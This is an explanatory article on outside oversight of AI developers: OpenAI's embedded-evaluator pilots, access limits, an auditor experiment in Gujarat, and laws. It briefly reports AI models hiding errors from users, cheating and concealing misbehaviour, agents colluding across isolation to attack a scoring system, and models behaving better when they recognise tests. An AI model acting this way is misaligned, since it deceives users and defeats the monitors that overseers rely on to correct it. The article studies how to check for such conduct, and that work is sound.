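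OpenAI could also require its Safety and Security Committee to approve the dismissal of any reviewer who had recently raised a safety concern. The committee could examine evidence too confidential to publish, and the reviewer could respond to it. Some reviewers might raise a weak concern to protect themselves from dismissal for poor work or a real leak. The committee would have to identify such cases, but it could suspend a suspected leaker's access to sensitive systems while it decided.

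## What do outside evaluators add to internal review?

An outside evaluator who can read a developer's records may find a failed review even if no employee dares to report it. The developer's executives do not decide the evaluator's salary or promotion, but they still decide whether to give the evaluator access, which records to share and, often, what the public may read afterwards.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

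### What the finished model cannot show

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. These tests help check the developer's own scores, but they mostly show what a model does when a tester gives it a task.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing a finished model is not enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst dangers may arise while staff are using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise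 would. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work itself. But the Hugging Face attack supports the conclusion, because it happened during development and testing a finished model could not have prevented it.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four claims about subversion that a developer should be able to make with confidence. Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors.

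- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the developer's staff were using it.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

An outside evaluator with only the finished model can directly test the second claim. To check the first, they need to know which tasks the model practised, what it did and how the developer scored it. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. An evaluator testing the finished model might catch it hiding an error, but they would need the training records to find out when the habit began and whether the scoring had encouraged it.

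The third claim depends on monitoring logs, and METR's work at OpenAI shows why it matters who reads them. In June 2026, METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol partly using incidents OpenAI had shared, in which the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, which it partly credited to the company's extensive monitoring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. In July, METR and Redwood Research began the inside review that exposed a possible gap in OpenAI's Codex monitoring. If nobody had read some of the traffic, OpenAI could not have shared incidents from it.

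An evaluator inside the company can also judge how good its tests are. In an invented example, a developer reports that its model behaved honestly in 99% of 500 test tasks. An evaluator who reads the tasks finds that 400 of them gave the model no reason to lie. All five failures came from the other 100, so the model lied in 5% of the tasks where lying could have helped it. The published score was accurate, but a reader of the system card could not have worked out the 5% rate from it.

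The fourth claim is the hardest to check, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* therefore calls for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators study or alter a model's internal computations as well as read its answers. Few developers would allow this over the internet, since it exposes much more of the model than a chat window.

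### The minimum conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that evaluates AI models. They set out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them or give them other significant business, and no payment should depend on their findings.
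- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
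- The company should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether with lawsuits or by causing them to lose their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff. The exceptions should protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Several signatories run or work for evaluation groups, so they would benefit from these conditions. The conditions are still a fair standard for OpenAI's pilots because Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" six days earlier.

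The table compares them with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's own announcement. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, is a company that studies how AI models work internally.

| | Minimum in the letter | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Several organisations across the main risks | Whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control, and whether anyone would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | How well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
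| Duration | None given | Four months, six people | First phase covers one run | Six weeks from early December | Open-ended |
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Agreed models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A few models, including their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
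| Contact with staff | Private talks with relevant staff | Only staff OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | Only researchers OpenAI has approved | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Right to publish | Findings and evidence | Two reports | Yes, after redaction | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as work progresses |
| Redaction | Temporary, for listed reasons only | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
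| Payment | None that depends on findings | Unclear | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |

OpenAI comes closest to the standard in choosing several evaluators and, at least for Transluce, in giving access to its board. Transluce will give its complete report to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Directors will therefore have one account of OpenAI's testing that no executive has summarised.

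The public will not see everything Transluce finds. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This rule would cover models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which the public has no other way to examine.

Under its terms, Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, thezvi reports. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If those records fell outside the agreed period and OpenAI declined to confirm the gap, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

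This still improves on the pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will also list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so refusing will somewhat damage OpenAI's reputation.

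Goodfire's work is harder to count as an outside check. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the results, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that helps OpenAI debug its training runs would be checking its own work if it later assessed whether those runs were safe.

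### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics focused on how these terms differed from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore cannot complain to these evaluators in confidence.

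The rule on contacts also affects what the evaluators can find out by themselves. Suppose 20 engineers worked on a training run and three of them know about a serious fault. An evaluator who picks five engineers at random has a 60% chance of meeting at least one of the three, and picking ten raises the chance to 89%. If OpenAI chooses the five, the chance could be zero even if nobody means to hide anything, because a manager asked to name helpful colleagues will probably think of the people who built the part that works.

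Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators examine. It cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Both critics have a grievance or an interest, since OpenAI dismissed Korbak and the magazine's parent organisation has sued the company.

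OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Its spokesperson said the assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving them access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they were the most important for checking its safety claims.

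The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI could still keep the promise, since it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, though the two organizations have not settled the details.

The need to protect confidential information justifies some of the limits on evaluators. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and escorts and company devices are a sensible response. The same concern gives OpenAI a reason to keep evaluators away from engineers who know the design of an unreleased model, but a much weaker reason to choose everyone evaluators may interview about a monitor that failed.

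thezvi welcomes the pilots as valuable work by credible groups, which OpenAI was under no legal obligation to accept. But he notes that OpenAI linked them to a White House agreement and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he reads this as a retreat. He hopes that the pilots will lead to fuller access.

### What Anthropic and other developers have done

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before its rivals, but OpenAI appears to have been the first to bring them in, according to *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, an Albanian article relaying a TechCrunch report.

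Anthropic had already let outsiders check some of its work. METR's *Featured Research* lists reviews of three Anthropic risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026, and a March 2026 exercise in which METR tried to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Reviewing a risk report is more limited than embedding, because the company has already chosen the questions and assembled the evidence. A reviewer can object to a weak argument but may not know about an incident the company left out.

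Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed companies rather than single models. It asked whether a company's internal agents could do harm, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is due, so its evaluators do not have to meet a launch deadline.

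The leaders of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also publicly supported embedded evaluators in September. But a social media post commits a company to almost nothing, and the terms show how much can change between a post and a signed agreement.

### Six days on the Hugging Face records

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested whether skilled evaluators with real access could work through the evidence. Two METR staff members and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt conducted it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

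METR published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. If all three investigators attended for all six days, each would have had to read a message or file about every seven seconds, eight hours a day, to get through them all. At a more realistic rate of one a minute, the three of them would have needed almost ten weeks. The evidence also included each agent's own record of reasoning and actions.

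The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details. He added that the field lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

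Despite these limits, the investigation gave the public access to facts previously available only inside OpenAI. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. If this is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive. But the conclusion about motive depends on interpreting a lot of text, much of which only AI agents had read. The number of agents involved deserves more confidence because it is easier to confirm from the records.

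Investigators can measure how far to trust such analysis by comparing the AI agents' judgements with their own. They could read 400 randomly chosen messages, which would take one person about a day at one message a minute. If the agents had misjudged 10% of all the messages, the sample would usually give an error rate between 7% and 13%. It would be much less useful for finding a single decisive message among 70,000, because it would have less than a 1% chance of including that message.

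Lack of time limited the investigators more than any lack of independence from OpenAI. Apollo's pilot has far more capacity, with six people for four months, but it also covers much more than a single incident. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

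### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report the results. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Working with the regulator, they randomly selected about half of 473 plants to follow new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not withhold payment. Technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second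 year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, while back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would make a plant that started in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from an accurate report.

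Because the researchers assigned plants to the groups at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the new rules caused the improvement. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the result does not depend on finding more honest auditors. But the plants received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally or back-checking their work would achieve alone.

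OpenAI chose all four of its evaluators, which is one similarity to the old system. METR and Transluce do not take its money, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still need its permission to do further evaluations. Transluce is negotiating a larger assessment for 2027 while it carries out the first one, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh report might find the next agreement harder to get. For a research group that depends on seeing unreleased models, losing access could be as damaging as losing a fee.

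Back-checks could carry over most easily. A second organisation could repeat a random selection of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint. If an evaluator had softened three of its ten main findings, a second team rechecking two of the ten at random would have a 53% chance of picking at least one softened finding. An evaluator that cared about its reputation would take that risk seriously.

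Assigning evaluators at random is harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could take the same measurements, whereas only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they have different skills. Sending an expert in biological weapons to examine a training run's scoring would protect independence but produce a worse assessment. A company could more easily randomise what the evaluators see. An outside body could pick training runs, weeks of logs and staff members at random from complete lists, so that the company could not choose the most flattering ones.

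Two other differences make the experiment a less certain guide. First, particulates have a legal limit and two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar results, whereas deception by an AI model has no comparable limit and two teams might reasonably disagree about whether a transcript shows it. Second, the factories cut their pollution partly because a regulator could punish or even close them. An honest report about an AI developer may have no such effect if the only people with any power who read it are the company's own directors.

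### Commitments and laws

Several governments have tried to make outside checks depend on more than the developer's goodwill. The measures in the table differ mainly in who chooses the checker and what a developer risks by failing.

| Measure | Who checks | When it applies | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | An external auditor, alongside internal controls and a board committee | To the six companies that signed | No legal penalty |
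| EU code of practice, 2025 | Qualified independent evaluators whom the developer appoints | To signatories' most capable models, with exceptions | Possible fines if the developer also breaches the AI Act |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies approved by the attorney general | Only when a developer sought certification | Loss of the certificate and the legal protection it brought |
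| California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form | Auditors enrolled with a state agency | From 2027, to the audits it covered | The public could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency |

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to have outsiders assess their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the November pilots support this commitment. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could satisfy it by choosing its own auditor and a narrow set of questions, an arrangement close to the one that failed in Gujarat.

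The EU's code is also voluntary, but it is backed by a law. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators assess the serious risks of their most capable models. They may skip this step if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception allows for a real shortage of evaluators, but it also means that a developer loses little by offering terms that good evaluators refuse.

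A developer that ignores the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, but it is not automatically fined. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of these measures, such an evaluation is the closest to a back-check, because the developer does not choose who carries it out.

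California's SB 813 would have made certification voluntary and given developers of certified models a stronger position if someone injured by the model sued. But developers could have looked for the most lenient approved certifier, which would have given certifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. The main protection against this was the attorney general's power to withdraw approval, which would have worked only if somebody checked the certificates. The bill might also have made it harder for victims to win compensation, weakening one of developers' financial reasons to review their models carefully.

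AB 1405 would have created a public list of AI auditors and restricted them from taking a job with a company soon after auditing it. The job restriction addresses a conflict of interest that central payment does not, since an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient this year even if OpenAI isn't paying them. OpenAI's protocol for the November pilots also includes cooling-off periods. Few people are qualified to do this work, though, and a long ban on moving between evaluators and developers could discourage researchers from becoming evaluators.

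Illinois legislators have also considered outside checks on AI developers, in SB 315. As in California, requiring developers to hire an auditor would not fix the problem seen in Gujarat if the developer could still choose the auditor, limit the questions and decline to renew the contract.
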